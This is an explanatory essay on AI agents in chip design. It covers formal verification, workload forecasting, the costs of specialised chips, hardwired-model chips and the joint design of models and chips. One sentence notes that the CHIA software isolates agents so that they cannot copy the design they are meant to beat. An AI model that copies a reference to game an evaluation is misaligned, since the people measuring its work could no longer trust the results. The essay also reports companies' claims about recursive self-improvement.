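The large model cost less than 30 cents per run. VeriSegue found all seven known faults in Gemmini, while FLAME found about one. In AxCore, VeriSegue found nine of the ten, and a formal solver found the tenth. The researchers traced the disagreements to 20 previously unknown causes, 11 of them bugs in the RTL. The faults in AxCore had cut the accuracy of an image-recognition network by 47.8 percentage points, and the researchers restored it with a correction that they checked formally.

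This is a large improvement, but the tests on the four larger designs left 23% to 42% of the RTL points uncovered. Before tape-out, a commercial team would have to cover those points or justify leaving them uncovered. Running the tests longer might not help much. On SonicBOOM, VeriSegue covered 150,000 points in 8 minutes and 160,000 in 16, but only about 163,000 after an hour. The complete list of functions offers little reassurance either, because people chose what to put on it.

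People also supplied the reference models, and these can be wrong. In 53 tests on Gemmini, the reference model accepted a program that the hardware correctly rejected. VeriSegue can produce such mismatches quickly and cheaply, but someone then has to work out whether the reference model or the hardware is wrong.

A proof checker can settle more of these questions by itself. For *AI with Authority*, Jason Hickey directed agents that wrote designs, specifications and proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step, so a proof that passes is as trustworthy from an unreliable agent as from a careful expert. Hickey read none of the proofs. In the mathematical part of the project, the kernel and the agents' checks on one another caught about 250 errors, and no incorrect proof entered the record.

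Expert teams used to spend years on verified systems, largely because proofs took so much work. Hickey's agents wrote more than 320,000 lines of Lean in 37 days. Almost all of this was pure mathematics and not part of the chip, but it suggests that writing proofs may not be an obstacle for much longer.

But the proofs covered only part of the chip. Hickey's first submission, which he later revised, had 902 flip-flops, 288 of them from designs that Lean had checked. Agents wrote ordinary RTL for the other 614. Lean also couldn't check the later steps, so separate solvers compared the Verilog with the Lean designs and the netlist with the Verilog. The processor is very small, and Hickey does not expect a physical chip until about May 2027.

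Hickey still had plenty to do while using the agents. During the last five days or so of the project, he spent about 37 hours working with them or watching them, nearly eight hours a day. He specializes in formal methods, so another engineer might have needed longer. But he could spend that time on the design and on deciding what to prove, while the kernel checked the proofs.

### What can a proof not settle?

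A proof shows that a design meets its specification, but the specification may not match what people wanted. An arbiter is a circuit that decides which of several units may use a shared memory. An engineer might specify, for example, that it must never give two units access at once. A circuit that never gives any unit access meets this requirement, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does.

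The engineer could add a requirement that every request eventually succeed, but that would allow a wait of an hour. A time limit would solve this, but to set one, the engineer has to know how long the other parts of the chip can wait, which may depend on the software.

Hickey's method addresses this problem both before and after the design work. Beforehand, a person writes the aim in ordinary language, and agents check it for contradictions and omissions. The agents then interview the person and use the answers to write the requirements and the tests for success. Afterwards, they restate what they have proved in simpler terms and prove that the simple version follows from the full one. The simple version may leave something out, but it cannot go beyond what they have proved.

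AI can therefore help people notice what they forgot to ask for. For instance, it could have prompted Verkor's engineers to say whether they cared how many cycles each instruction took. But Hickey treats the person's answers as the standard for judging everything else, and no checker can verify that those answers are right. If the chip will run programs that nobody has written yet, some of the answers will be guesses.

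## Who decides what a chip is for, and does that limit progress?

Before software can search for a better chip, customers and engineers have to define "better" by choosing the chip's workload, price and power limit, and the existing software it has to run. If they choose badly, a faster design process delivers the wrong chip sooner. Some people therefore see this choice as the bottleneck. Huxiu reports that AI models sometimes start to need new kinds of computation before a chip is finished, so its architecture no longer supports what buyers need.

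Two chips can also rank differently under different goals. OpenAI is short of electricity for its data centres, not money or floor space, so Jalapeño's designers tried to get as much text as possible out of each megawatt. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño beats Nvidia's Rubin on that measure but produces about the same amount of text per dollar. Rubin's figures include a software shortcut that Jalapeño doesn't use yet, so Jalapeño may eventually produce more per dollar too. A company with plenty of power and a tight budget would have had much less reason to build it. No layout tool or language model can work out from the circuit which measure matters, because that depends on things like how long a data centre has to wait for a grid connection.

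A chip's cost is just as hard to determine. Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google’s TPUv4i*, advise designers to aim for a low total cost of ownership, which includes the electricity a chip uses over its life, rather than a low purchase price. But to calculate that cost, designers have to know how long the chip will stay useful.

### Guessing what models will need in eight years

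Jouppi (2024), who helped design Google's TPUs, wrote in *ML*, the slides of a talk about them, "We don't know what models will be in 2-8 years." He gets that range by assuming that a chip takes at least a year to design and at least another to deploy, then stays in service for six or more years. A team that starts in January 2027 is designing for models that people will run between about 2029 and 2035.

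Jouppi himself nearly made a mistake on the first TPU when he proposed a hardwired unit for convolution, which slides a small grid of numbers across an image. The unit would have made image recognition more efficient, but the idea lasted only a day. Researchers kept changing the grid's size and how they applied it, so a fixed unit would soon have been useless. Image recognition was an important early use of the TPU, but within a couple of years it was only a small part of the workload.

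The team gave up the last 10-20% of possible optimisation so that the chip would not be obsolete after a year. It relied on the much safer forecast that future models would still be based on tensor arithmetic (operations on large arrays of numbers). That forecast was right, even though nobody on the team could have described a modern language model in 2013.

Model size was harder to predict than the type of arithmetic. Jouppi's slides show image models growing by about 78% a year in the early period, and models in general growing about tenfold a year by 2024. Over four years, a model would become ten times as large at the first rate and 10,000 times as large at the second. He therefore warns against saving money on memory. Extra memory raises a chip's initial cost but can add years to its useful life.

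Google's engineers had written down these lessons but still could not avoid the problem. They designed the TPUv4i specifically for inference, yet it could not run Google's best models, such as the language model PaLM, according to SemiAnalysis' *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy*. The same article lists designing around one type of model as one reason most AI hardware start-ups fail.

It also points out that the TPUv4 and Nvidia's A100 could not have been designed with large language models in mind, yet both run them well. A wrong guess about the workload does much less damage when the chip is flexible, and keeping the first TPU flexible meant giving up only 10-20% of the possible optimisation. That loss matters, but a new generation of chips usually gains much more.

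### One general chip or two special ones?

OpenAI's engineers had to make a similar guess within inference. A model first reads the whole prompt, a step called prefill that takes a lot of arithmetic. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, a step called decode, whose speed depends mostly on memory. A company can build a separate chip for each step, but then it has to decide how many of each to buy, and the right proportion depends on the length of the prompts and answers.

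Shan and colleagues report that this proportion changed significantly as models went from recalling knowledge to reasoning at length and then to working as agents. OpenAI therefore chose a single pool of identical chips that can do both steps.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this worry. Suppose a company has 100 general chips, each of which does one unit of work per second, and each request takes one unit of prefill and one of decode. The company can handle 50 requests a second. If it had instead bought 50 prefill chips and 50 decode chips, each 30% faster at its own job, it could handle 65. Then people start using agents, and a typical request takes half a unit of prefill and one and a half of decode. The general chips still handle 50 requests a second, but the specialized chips handle only about 43, because the decode chips are overloaded while two-thirds of the prefill capacity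 sits idle.

Jalapeño is still a specialised chip, since OpenAI designed it for inference and left training to other hardware, but it is unusually flexible within inference. Its matrix engine works well on small matrices, so a model with awkward dimensions doesn't slow it down much. OpenAI's engineers also got it to run the video game Doom.

We don't yet know whether OpenAI guessed right about agents. The published benchmarks used single requests with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. Long agent sessions put more strain on memory and on the software that manages it, but Shan and colleagues had not seen results from their own test of such sessions. They expect most of the chips to leave the factory towards the end of 2027, more than three years after design work began.

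Google, by contrast, makes separate chips for training and inference. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* describes how the two designs differ in memory and in how chips are connected to each other. According to Creative Strategies' *Google’s TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck*, Google designs around the workloads it expects in two to three years. It probably runs enough training and inference to keep both chips busy, which a smaller company could not count on.

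AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has said that no single kind of chip suits every job. She still expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can support new models, according to *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격* (권, 2026).

### Old software and neglected ideas

A new chip also has to run existing software. The strictest requirement is binary compatibility, which means finished programs run on the new chip unchanged, so it must support every instruction its predecessor did. Jouppi and colleagues found compiler compatibility more important for TPUs. Programmers keep the same source code, and a compiler translates it for each generation, so engineers can change the instructions. This makes the compiler critical, and McLellan (2021), in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*, uses Intel's Itanium processor as an example of an architecture whose success depended on its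 compilers.

Google's customers wanted a model to behave the same way on the chip that served it as on the chip that trained it. Jouppi quotes Luiz Barroso, a Google engineer, who wanted to "train models overnight and deploy them the next day" without help from machine-learning experts. Small differences in arithmetic can prevent this. Subtle problems with storing numbers in fewer bits once delayed the launch of a Google model by months.

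AI may loosen these constraints, as it did when Codex wrote kernels for Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues think that if the chip succeeds, it will show that the industry has worried too much about perfect, universal compilers. A company that can have its software rewritten for every new chip has far more freedom in designing the chip. But it still has to check that the rewritten programs give the right answers, and the requirements of a bank or an advertising business may be much harder to meet than those of a benchmark.

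Hardware also affects which ideas researchers pursue. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers who try other ideas get slow programs and poor results, so a good idea can look like a failure for years. Hooker argues that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue ideas the chips don't suit.

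*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to language models. Deep learning took off with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that ran well on GPUs, so the lottery can speed up research by concentrating it on something that works. But chips optimised for Transformers, the design behind most current language models, could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of writing it one token at a time.

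If that is right, choosing the next chip by measuring today's workloads favors the programs that current chips already run well. People run Transformers partly because current chips are good at them. Engineers measure those programs, build a chip that runs them even faster, and give researchers another reason to stay with Transformers. An AI agent that tunes designs on the most popular programs would speed up this cycle, and every benchmark would show an improvement.

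It is hard to say how much the lottery slows progress, because we rarely find out how the losing ideas would have done on hardware built for them. Cheap design could help us find out for some of them. For example, Frostbite's agents produced a complete layout based on interaction nets, a neglected idea that few companies would have paid a full team of engineers to try.

### How many chips pay for a design?

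A company that builds a specialised chip pays the same design cost whether it makes a hundred copies or a million. Thompson and Spanuth (2021) explain in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* why this kept specialised processors rare for decades. Makers of general processors could spread their costs over a huge market, and sales paid for the next improvement, which brought in more customers. A buyer who wanted more speed could wait for next year's processor.

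Their model compares how much work each option does over a period T that makes the two equally expensive. The specialised processor has constant performance Pₛ, while the general one starts at Pᵤ and improves at a rate r as its owner upgrades. The specialised processor is the better choice if:

Pₛ × T > Pᵤ × (e^(rT) − 1) / r

For example, a specialised processor might start out twice as fast as general ones. If general processors improve by 48% a year, they average 3.1 times their original speed over five years, so the specialised one is slower on average. If they improve by 8% a year, they average only 1.2 times their original speed, and the specialised one is much faster.

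Thompson and Spanuth then added the fixed costs, which they put at about $80 million for a leading-edge chip in 2018, and calculated how many processors a buyer would need.

| Initial speed advantage of the special chip | Chips needed if general processors improve 48% a year | Chips needed if they improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

General processors typically improved at a rate of 48% at the peak of Moore's Law, but at 8% from 2008 to 2013. As that improvement slowed, a dedicated chip became worthwhile for far more applications.

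Their general processor is a CPU, though. A company considering a custom AI accelerator today would otherwise buy GPUs, and those are improving fast. Shan and colleagues put the performance per megawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems at 5.4 times that of its earlier GB200 systems. So if AI helps Nvidia improve its GPUs faster, more specialized chips will also have to perform better to be worth building.

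AI should also lower the fixed cost, by an amount that depends on how much of that cost is engineering. Suppose a company spends $200 million designing a chip, including $150 million on engineering, and each chip saves it $2,000 compared with buying a general-purpose one. The company needs 100,000 chips to break even ($200 million / $2,000). The table shows how that number changes as the costs fall.

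| | Engineering | Everything else | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $150 million | $50 million | 100,000 |
| Engineering ten times cheaper | $15 million | $50 million | 32,500 |
| Engineering free | $0 | $50 million | 25,000 |
| Engineering ten times cheaper, the rest halved | $15 million | $25 million | 20,000 |

Making engineering ten times cheaper cuts the number of chips the company needs by about two-thirds, which would open many new markets. Further savings on engineering barely matter, because the company would still need 25,000 chips even if engineering were free.

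The other $50 million pays for masks, licensed blocks and software. On a 3-nanometre process, masks can cost about $40 million, and a design agent can't change what the factory charges. Licensed blocks are ready-made circuits, for example for connecting the chip to memory. An agent could write a new one, but customers pay for blocks that have already been verified, and Huxiu counts this stock of mature circuits among the industry's main barriers to newcomers. AI is most likely to lower the minimum cost of a chip by making software cheaper, if other companies can repeat what OpenAI did with its kernels.

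A company can avoid most of the mask cost by using an older process. At 28 nanometres, the total fixed cost might fall to $5 million and the break-even point to 2,500 chips. But a chip made on an older process will often be slower and use more power than a new GPU, which could eliminate the $2,000 saving per chip.

Investors in AI chip design use bigger numbers. Sequoia's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the average cost of a 3-nanometre design at $600-650 million, with 50-70% spent on labour and 5-15% on EDA tools. On those figures, making labour ten times cheaper would cut the total by 45-63%. The design would still cost at least $220 million, more than the total cost of the invented project above.

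### Would cheap, fast design remove the need to guess?

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini attribute these limits to the time and money that chip design requires. When a chip takes years and hundreds of millions of dollars to design, its buyers have to predict what they will need, and they build only chips that almost everybody can use. If design were fast and cheap, they could wait until they knew what they needed. Sequoia quotes their prediction that "everyone will be able to customize", which would bring much more new hardware.

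This is a good reply to the claim that application needs are a fixed limit. Much of the forecasting problem comes from the delay between choosing a workload and using the chip. A team that can design a chip in two weeks can wait until a new kind of model becomes popular and then design a chip for it.

But design is only part of that delay. On Jouppi's timetable, eliminating the design year would shorten an eight-year forecast to seven. Most of those seven years are the chip's service life. Its owner could replace it after two years instead of six, but would then pay for three times as many chips, and cheaper design doesn't by itself make them cheaper to manufacture.

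Faster design and cheaper design also help different buyers. A company that makes a million accelerators spreads a $200 million design over all of them, at $200 each, so it would gain little from cheaper engineering but a lot from an earlier launch. Sequoia cites reports from 2024 that a delay of several months to Nvidia's Blackwell chips could cost more than $10 billion in revenue, at least 15 times its figure for designing a 3-nanometre chip. A company that needs only 10,000 chips would have to recover $20,000 on each for the same design, so the design cost determines whether the chip gets made at all.

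Two start-ups, Ricursive and Architect Labs, want to serve buyers like these. Both talk about a "designless" industry, by analogy with "fabless" companies, which design chips but pay someone else to manufacture them. The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M* describes an offer in which a customer brings a workload and gets the silicon to run it. Architect Labs is going after the custom-chip business of Broadcom and Marvell, which together earn tens of billions of dollars a year from chips, mostly for a few giant customers.

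The fabless precedent is encouraging. Once companies could rent a factory, people started chip businesses, including Nvidia, that could never have paid for their own. That demand was hard to see beforehand because nobody without a factory could act on it. There could be similar hidden demand among companies without a design team.

TSMC can make many customers' chips in one factory, so the customers share its enormous cost. A designless supplier's customers can share its AI system, but each new chip on an advanced process normally needs its own masks. Huxiu also expects such suppliers to have trouble getting good training data, because established chip companies may treat them as competitors.

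"Bring a workload" is also a bigger demand than it sounds. Architect Labs' staff wrote the architectural specification for Redwood and picked the 25 test programs for Frostbite. An outside customer would have to provide something similar, and it would have to stay right for as long as the chip is in use. A maker of warehouse robots may well manage that, since it knows which cameras the robots have and what they need to recognise. A company that serves language models knows much less about its workloads over the next three years.

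Customers who can predict their workloads often save less on each chip. If the robot maker saves $50 per robot, even the cheaper design in the table, with fixed costs of $65 million, would pay off only after 1.3 million robots. A design on an older process, with fixed costs of $5 million, would pay off after 100,000 robots, which a successful company might sell.

Thompson and Spanuth describe others who would be left out. Some calculations gain little from special hardware. An expert told them, for example, that a database processor would be very useful, but that the calculations don't suit one. Scientists with rare problems need too few chips to justify designing one. Thousands of small users might together need enough chips, but they can't easily organise a joint order. Cheap design helps the scientists somewhat, but it doesn't help with databases. The small users may benefit more if a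 cloud company pays for the chip and rents it out.

### A chip that can run only one model

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has taken specialisation about as far as it can go. It builds a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, into the circuit itself. The weights are already where the multiplication happens, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory, which takes much of an ordinary accelerator's time and energy. Ljubisa Bajic, one of the founders, told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores four bits and does the related multiplication (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026).

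The first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic says HC1 produces 17,000 tokens per second for one user, nearly ten times as many as the best alternative, while costing 20 times less to build and using a tenth of the power. Taalas measured the speed itself. *AI inference cast in silicon*, from heise online, calls HC1 a technology demonstrator. The chip stores each weight in only three or six bits, which makes the model's answers somewhat worse than on a GPU.

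If the advantage is even half that big, Jouppi's 10-20% badly understates what a company gives up by keeping a chip flexible. But the two figures describe different choices. Jouppi's team considered a special circuit for one operation on a chip that would still fetch its weights from memory. Taalas removes the fetching, which it can do only because the weights never change.

Taalas is a useful test of the designless idea because its customers hand over a finished model and wouldn't have to specify much else. According to SiliconANGLE, only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next, and Taalas says it can go from weights to working cards in two months. So the fixed cost of each new design is already small, and nobody has to predict what the model will look like. Taalas estimates, according to The Next Platform, that training a model costs 100 times as much as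 getting custom chips for it in reasonable numbers. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the chips would cost $10 million.

Bajic's team made each new chip cheap by finding an architecture in which almost nothing has to change from one chip to the next. AI design agents don't appear to be responsible for this. Bajic called the project "a throwback to the 1970s" and described a lot of transistor-level design and hand layout.

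Large models will be more complicated because they have to be split across several chips. The next version, HC2, should hold about 20 billion weights per chip, and The Next Platform guesses that DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion, would take around 35 cards. Each would hold a different part of the model, so each would need its own version of the two layers. Making all these versions would still be cheap compared with training a leading model, but a mistake or a late change to the weights could affect all 35.

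A Taalas customer still has to forecast how long people will want the model. If the model's owner replaces it a year after finishing it, the chips are useful for ten months. The chip accepts LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour, but a new model requires a new chip.

Ten months of use may be enough to justify a chip built for one model. A general accelerator that stays in service for six years lasts about seven times as long, but if Taalas's hardware really costs a twentieth as much for the same model, its cost per month of use would still be only a little over a third of the general chip's. With a conventional two-year design cycle, the chips would arrive after the model had gone out of use. This supports Goldie and Mirhoseini's argument, since in this case a fast turnaround makes an otherwise impossible product plausible.

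It is less clear that high design costs kept such chips off the market. Bajic says 24 people brought HC1 out for $30 million, which Google, Nvidia or Meta could have paid at any time. More likely, no single model had enough users for long enough, and few engineers thought the idea was worth trying. Bajic calls it "a clever thing that nobody saw because nobody went down this path". The price may also be misleading, because many of the team had worked together for over 20 years. If there are only a few such teams in the world, AI that could replace one would matter more than the $30 million suggests.

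The evidence on demand is mixed. Bajic admits that the first model is "clearly not on the leading edge", and says that Taalas chose it partly because it was small and open. The Next Platform thinks demand will grow because the time between major model releases is getting longer and users are becoming attached to the models they have. It imagines orders of a few hundred thousand to a few million chips. Orders that large would easily cover the fixed costs, but they depend on companies continuing to use a model unchanged after they have a better one.

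박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, reports that AMD completed its purchase of Taalas, which makes hardwired chips, on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares. Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on certain conditions, which limits AMD's losses if things go badly. AMD plans to use the chips alongside its Instinct GPUs, not to replace them. A customer could then keep new models on GPUs and move a model to hardwired chips once it looked likely to stay in use.

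Before the sale, Taalas planned to run a leading model on HC2 this winter. Large orders for that chip would show that demand for single-model hardware had existed all along. But if the owners of the best models prefer to be able to replace them every few months, cheaper design won't persuade them to buy chips that run only one model.

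## Can AI design models and chips together, so that people need not choose the workload?

Taalas waits for a finished model and then builds a chip for it. An AI company could instead design the two together. This is a good reply to the argument that future workloads are too hard to predict, because the people who make a model can change it to suit the chip. If one AI system designed both, the company would choose a shape for its models and build the chip to match, so nobody would have to guess in 2027 what shape models will have in 2031.

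Azalia Mirhoseini told Sequoia Capital that she expects faster chip design to allow this "co-evolution of workloads, applications and chips".

### One search over the model and the chip

Usually one team chooses the model's dimensions and another writes the software, for a chip that a third team designed years earlier. In a joint search, a program makes these choices together. It proposes the model's dimensions, the number of bits in each weight, where to store the numbers, and the circuits that do the arithmetic. Simulators estimate the combination's speed, chip area and power use, and the program uses the results to make a better proposal.

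Suppose a chip has one grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, and a model uses weight matrices of 1,100 by 1,100. The chip processes each matrix in tiles the size of the grid, five in each direction or 25 in total, and the software fills the unused parts of the outer tiles with zeros. Multiplying by those zeros takes as long as multiplying by real weights, so the chip wastes about 26% of its arithmetic. The table shows three ways to reduce the waste, where one unit of time is the time the chip takes to process one tile.

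| Change | Size of each matrix | Time per matrix | Arithmetic wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 by 1,100 | 25 | 26% |
| Shrink the model | 1,024 by 1,024 | 16 | 0% |
| Enlarge the model | 1,280 by 1,280 | 25 | 0% |
| Use four grids of 128 by 128 | 1,100 by 1,100 | about 20 | 9% |

Shrinking the model removes 13% of its weights but saves 36% of the time. Enlarging it adds 35% more weights but adds no time. A joint search can consider changing both the chip's grids and the model's matrices, whereas a designer who has to accept one can change only the other.

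The example assumes that arithmetic limits the speed. When a model generates its answer, the limit is usually memory traffic, so storing each weight in fewer bits helps more. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the memory traffic for weights, but the chip then needs multipliers that suit 4-bit numbers, and the model's answers may get worse.

The best amount of memory also depends on the model's design. *Coco* (Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that helps Google's TPU architects run simulations and explain the results. The system compared Google's Ironwood TPU with a version of the newer TPU 8i that had 384 megabytes of fast on-chip memory instead of 128. The extra memory helped with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks ("experts") for each token, but only if the model had fewer than 64 experts and a time limit of under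 two seconds. Under those conditions, the chip could load the experts' weights ahead of time. A company that chose the number of experts and the size of the memory together could avoid paying for memory its models can't use.

Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, write the search for a chip and its software like this:

minimise the largest value of L / L_ref, subject to A ≤ A_max

L is the time the design takes for one kind of task, such as reading a prompt or writing an answer. L_ref is the time a reference design takes for the same task, and A is the chip's area. Minimising the largest ratio stops the search from speeding up one task at the expense of another.

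Ding and Shang treat the AI model as fixed. To choose the model too, the search would need another condition, such as Q ≥ Q_min, where Q measures how good the model's answers are. Somebody has to define Q, and a chip simulator can't calculate it.

### What have agents designed jointly so far?

In Ding and Shang's system, Formulaic, an agent lists the open design choices and the conditions a correct design must meet. A mathematical solver searches for the best combination of choices, and other programs check and measure the result. To improve the chip, Formulaic identifies which hardware limits slow the software and calculates how much time relaxing each one slightly would save. It then relaxes the limit that saves the most time per unit of added chip area, and repeats the process.

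Ding and Shang tested this in simulation on a GPU design called Ventus, running a small Qwen model. Changing only the software cut worst-case clock cycles to 93% of the reference. Changing the chip as well cut them to 43%, within the same area limit. In a separate study, one way of dividing matrices into tiles was slower on the original chip but became part of the best design once the chip changed. Separate hardware and software teams could easily miss such a combination, because the tiling looks like a mistake on the original chip.

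The 43% figure is partly an extrapolation from shorter prompts. Ding and Shang tested the parts of Formulaic separately and left running the whole loop on one design to future work.

*CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) offers free software for building loops of this kind. The software connects AI models to simulators, layout tools and FPGAs, and can isolate the agents so they don't copy the design they are supposed to beat. In one test, agents added features to BOOM, an open-source processor. The new version was faster, stayed within its limits on clock rate and area, and correctly ran a standard set of programs with more than 25 trillion instructions. When designing Frostbite, Architect Labs' agents changed even more at once, including the compiler, instruction set and layout.

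Agents did much worse in a test where they had to decide which part of a program to speed up. *HSCO-Bench* (Tsai, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on ten applications, mostly image classifiers and small language models. For each application, the agent had to find the slow part, design an accelerator for it, connect the accelerator to a simple processor on an FPGA, and change the program to use it.

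Only two of the five models produced working systems. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 70% of the time, and its designs ran the applications 2.32 times as fast on average as the processor alone. The best speedup was 16.22 times. An accelerator should easily beat a simple processor, so the average is unimpressive. The agents were told to make each program as fast as possible within the space on the FPGA, but no design used more than an additional 24% of that space. The test dates from May 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

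*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents in November on the narrower job of writing RTL that ran particular Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with exactly the right arithmetic. This is difficult because an error in a model's stored numbers may not affect its output until later. In one example, a faulty circuit first stored a wrong number at step 2 but did not produce a wrong token until step 6, so a short test of its output would have missed the fault.

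Of 69 designs that had passed the hidden tests, 45 failed when the researchers tried new inputs and conditions. More than a third of agents' attempts to speed up a correct design ended without a correct one.

Checking designs would be harder in a joint search, because the correct answers change whenever the model or its number format does. Wang and colleagues supplied a software reference that gave the exact value of every stored number. When the test results also included the location of the first wrong number, agents needed 6.5 hours of work per accepted design instead of 13.4. A joint search would need a new reference for every model it considered. AI could probably write those references, but a mistake in one could end up in the chip.

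In all of these systems, people chose the programs or AI models that the hardware had to run. *Agentic AI for Heterogeneous System Design Across Chip, Scale-Up, and Scale-Out Domains* (2026) describes agents that jointly choose the chips and the networks between them, but it leaves out how to arrange the work inside each chip. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested AI design methods on accelerators, and that nobody knows how well these methods would work for the computing and memory systems of real accelerators.

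### Ricursive's plan and its first model

Ricursive Intelligence (2025), founded by Goldie and Mirhoseini, announced at its launch that it aims to close "the recursive self-improvement loop between AI and the chips that ...". The founders argue that chips better suited to AI should lead to better models, because models improve predictably with more computing, a finding known as scaling laws.

Ricursive raised $35 million at its launch in December 2025, at a valuation of $750 million. Less than two months later it raised another $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented it. Nvidia's venture-capital arm took part. Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* that the company had fewer than ten employees at the time. The valuation reflected what investors expected of the founders, since such a small company had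 had little time to produce anything.

Ricursive's founders described a two-phase plan to Sequoia Capital. The company would first help companies such as Nvidia and AMD design their chips faster, and would later provide chips to any company with a large enough workload. The founders hoped to release a first product within a year. They do not expect language models to be enough, because placing millions of connected components is a different kind of problem. They plan to combine the models with specialised programs. They also want to train on synthetic designs, partly because they have promised to keep customers' data separate.

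Ricursive Intelligence's main technical release by December 2026 was a language model. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* puts the model's full development cost at $32 million. The model scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents, slightly ahead of an American open model nearly eight times its size.

Ricursive designed Ripple to run efficiently on Nvidia's existing chips. It chose a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, over the mixtures of experts that other labs favour, partly because a dense model was simpler to train. Training used 40% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate without custom kernels. This is half of joint design, which would also adapt the chip to the model.

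Ripple's fit to its chips was probably not the main reason it was cheap. Ricursive tested changes to the model and its training data, and found that together they cut the computing needed for a given performance on code by up to a factor of 16. Going from 40% of the chips' peak arithmetic to 100% would cut the chip time needed by a factor of 2.5 at most.

Ricursive's chip-design platform runs on a variant of Ripple, but the announcement gives no results for any chip designed with the platform. Ricursive has shown that it can train a strong model cheaply, which is useful for its plan, but it has not yet shown publicly that the model leads to better chips.

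### Did Redwood help to design its successor?

Architect Labs claims to have gone further. According to *Redwood*, a Qwen model running on the Redwood accelerator helped design the chip's next version. The company calls this "an early step toward recursive self-improvement". Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, which carries the company's announcement in Chinese, adds that other programs could send requests to the model on Redwood, and that the model found ways to improve the accelerator's timing and kernels at almost no running cost.

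So a model running on AI-designed hardware did contribute to that hardware's successor, as Good's argument requires. But the reported improvements were to details of the design, and people had written its specification. Neither account gives the number of improvements or how much faster they made the new version.

Redwood's speed probably made little difference. A model gives nearly the same answers on any chip that runs it correctly, so Qwen could have found the same improvements on a GPU. A better chip would help by letting the model make more attempts in the same time or for the same money. But Redwood's advantage over the Jetson is only a projection, and Qwen was running on the slower FPGA version.

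Even if their language models ran on a much faster chip, the agents would still have to wait for other tools. Architect Labs excludes tests of the complete chip from its 48-hour figure for changing the design, because the EDA tools determine how long those tests take. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, one full round of checks and synthesis on a reference design took 162 minutes. An agent that ran four such rounds would spend almost 11 of its 12 hours on them, and a faster chip would shorten only the remaining time.

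Architect Labs could measure Redwood's contribution by running the same model on Redwood and on a GPU, with the same power budget, and counting the useful improvements each run produces in a week.

### Who would tell the search what to aim for?

A system that designed both the model and the chip would still need someone to define Q. Ricursive wanted a good coding agent, so it added more code to the training data and measured progress on code. A company that wanted to translate speech or control robots would have chosen different data and measures, and might have needed a different chip. Customers decide which of these abilities they will pay for, and designers cannot learn that from a simulator.

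This is a much weaker limit than having to forecast the workload in detail. A short instruction such as "Build the best coding agent that can run on this much electricity" could stay useful for years, although the right number of experts or bits per weight may change within months. A joint system could make those technical choices, while people made the commercial ones.

Measuring Q would be expensive, though. A simulator can score a chip that nobody has built, but finding out how good a model is requires training it. Ricursive saved money by testing its ideas on small models first, and the results were sometimes misleading. One change made no difference to the smallest models but helped those with 4 billion parameters or more. Another helped the smaller models but not the one with 4 billion, so Ricursive rejected it. A search that trained only the smallest models could have rejected the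 first change and accepted the second.

The search would also have to train its candidate models on existing chips. A model that would run well on a new kind of chip but badly on a GPU would take more GPU time to test, so a search with a fixed compute budget would try fewer models like it.

### Getting stuck with today's designs

Joint design could therefore strengthen Hooker's hardware lottery through both the chip and the model. In *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (2026), agents search for the best chip for a fixed list of matrix multiplications, each weighted by the GPU time it takes. Ricursive instead fitted its model to the GPUs.

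Extropic, a start-up whose chips use randomness to calculate, expects its hardware to lead eventually to new kinds of model. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) explains that, for now, the start-up is adapting Transformers to its chip and sharing the work with GPUs, because companies already run so many Transformers and own so many GPUs.

A joint search could also help good ideas that run poorly on existing chips, because it can test an unusual model on a chip that would suit it. Whether it does depends on how far from current designs people let it search, and how much they will spend training candidates that will probably fail.

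A company that builds a chip for one kind of model also risks having to redesign it, because models may change. In DGT Industrial's *ElastixAI Emerges From Stealth With FPGA Approach to Gen AI Supercomputing*, Rastegari of ElastixAI recalls start-ups that had to redesign their chips when mixture-of-experts models appeared. His company sells an alternative to custom chips, so he has a reason to stress this risk. A lab that makes its own models could keep its chip by ignoring a new model design, but its rivals would then have better models.

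New model designs may also bring larger gains than fitting a model closely to the chip. Ricursive's changes to its model and data cut the computing needed by a factor of up to 16, while changing the chip in Ding and Shang's simulation gave 2.2 times the speed of changing the software alone. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that a lab shouldn't stop changing its models for several years just to keep its chips fully used.

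### Can the simulators be trusted?

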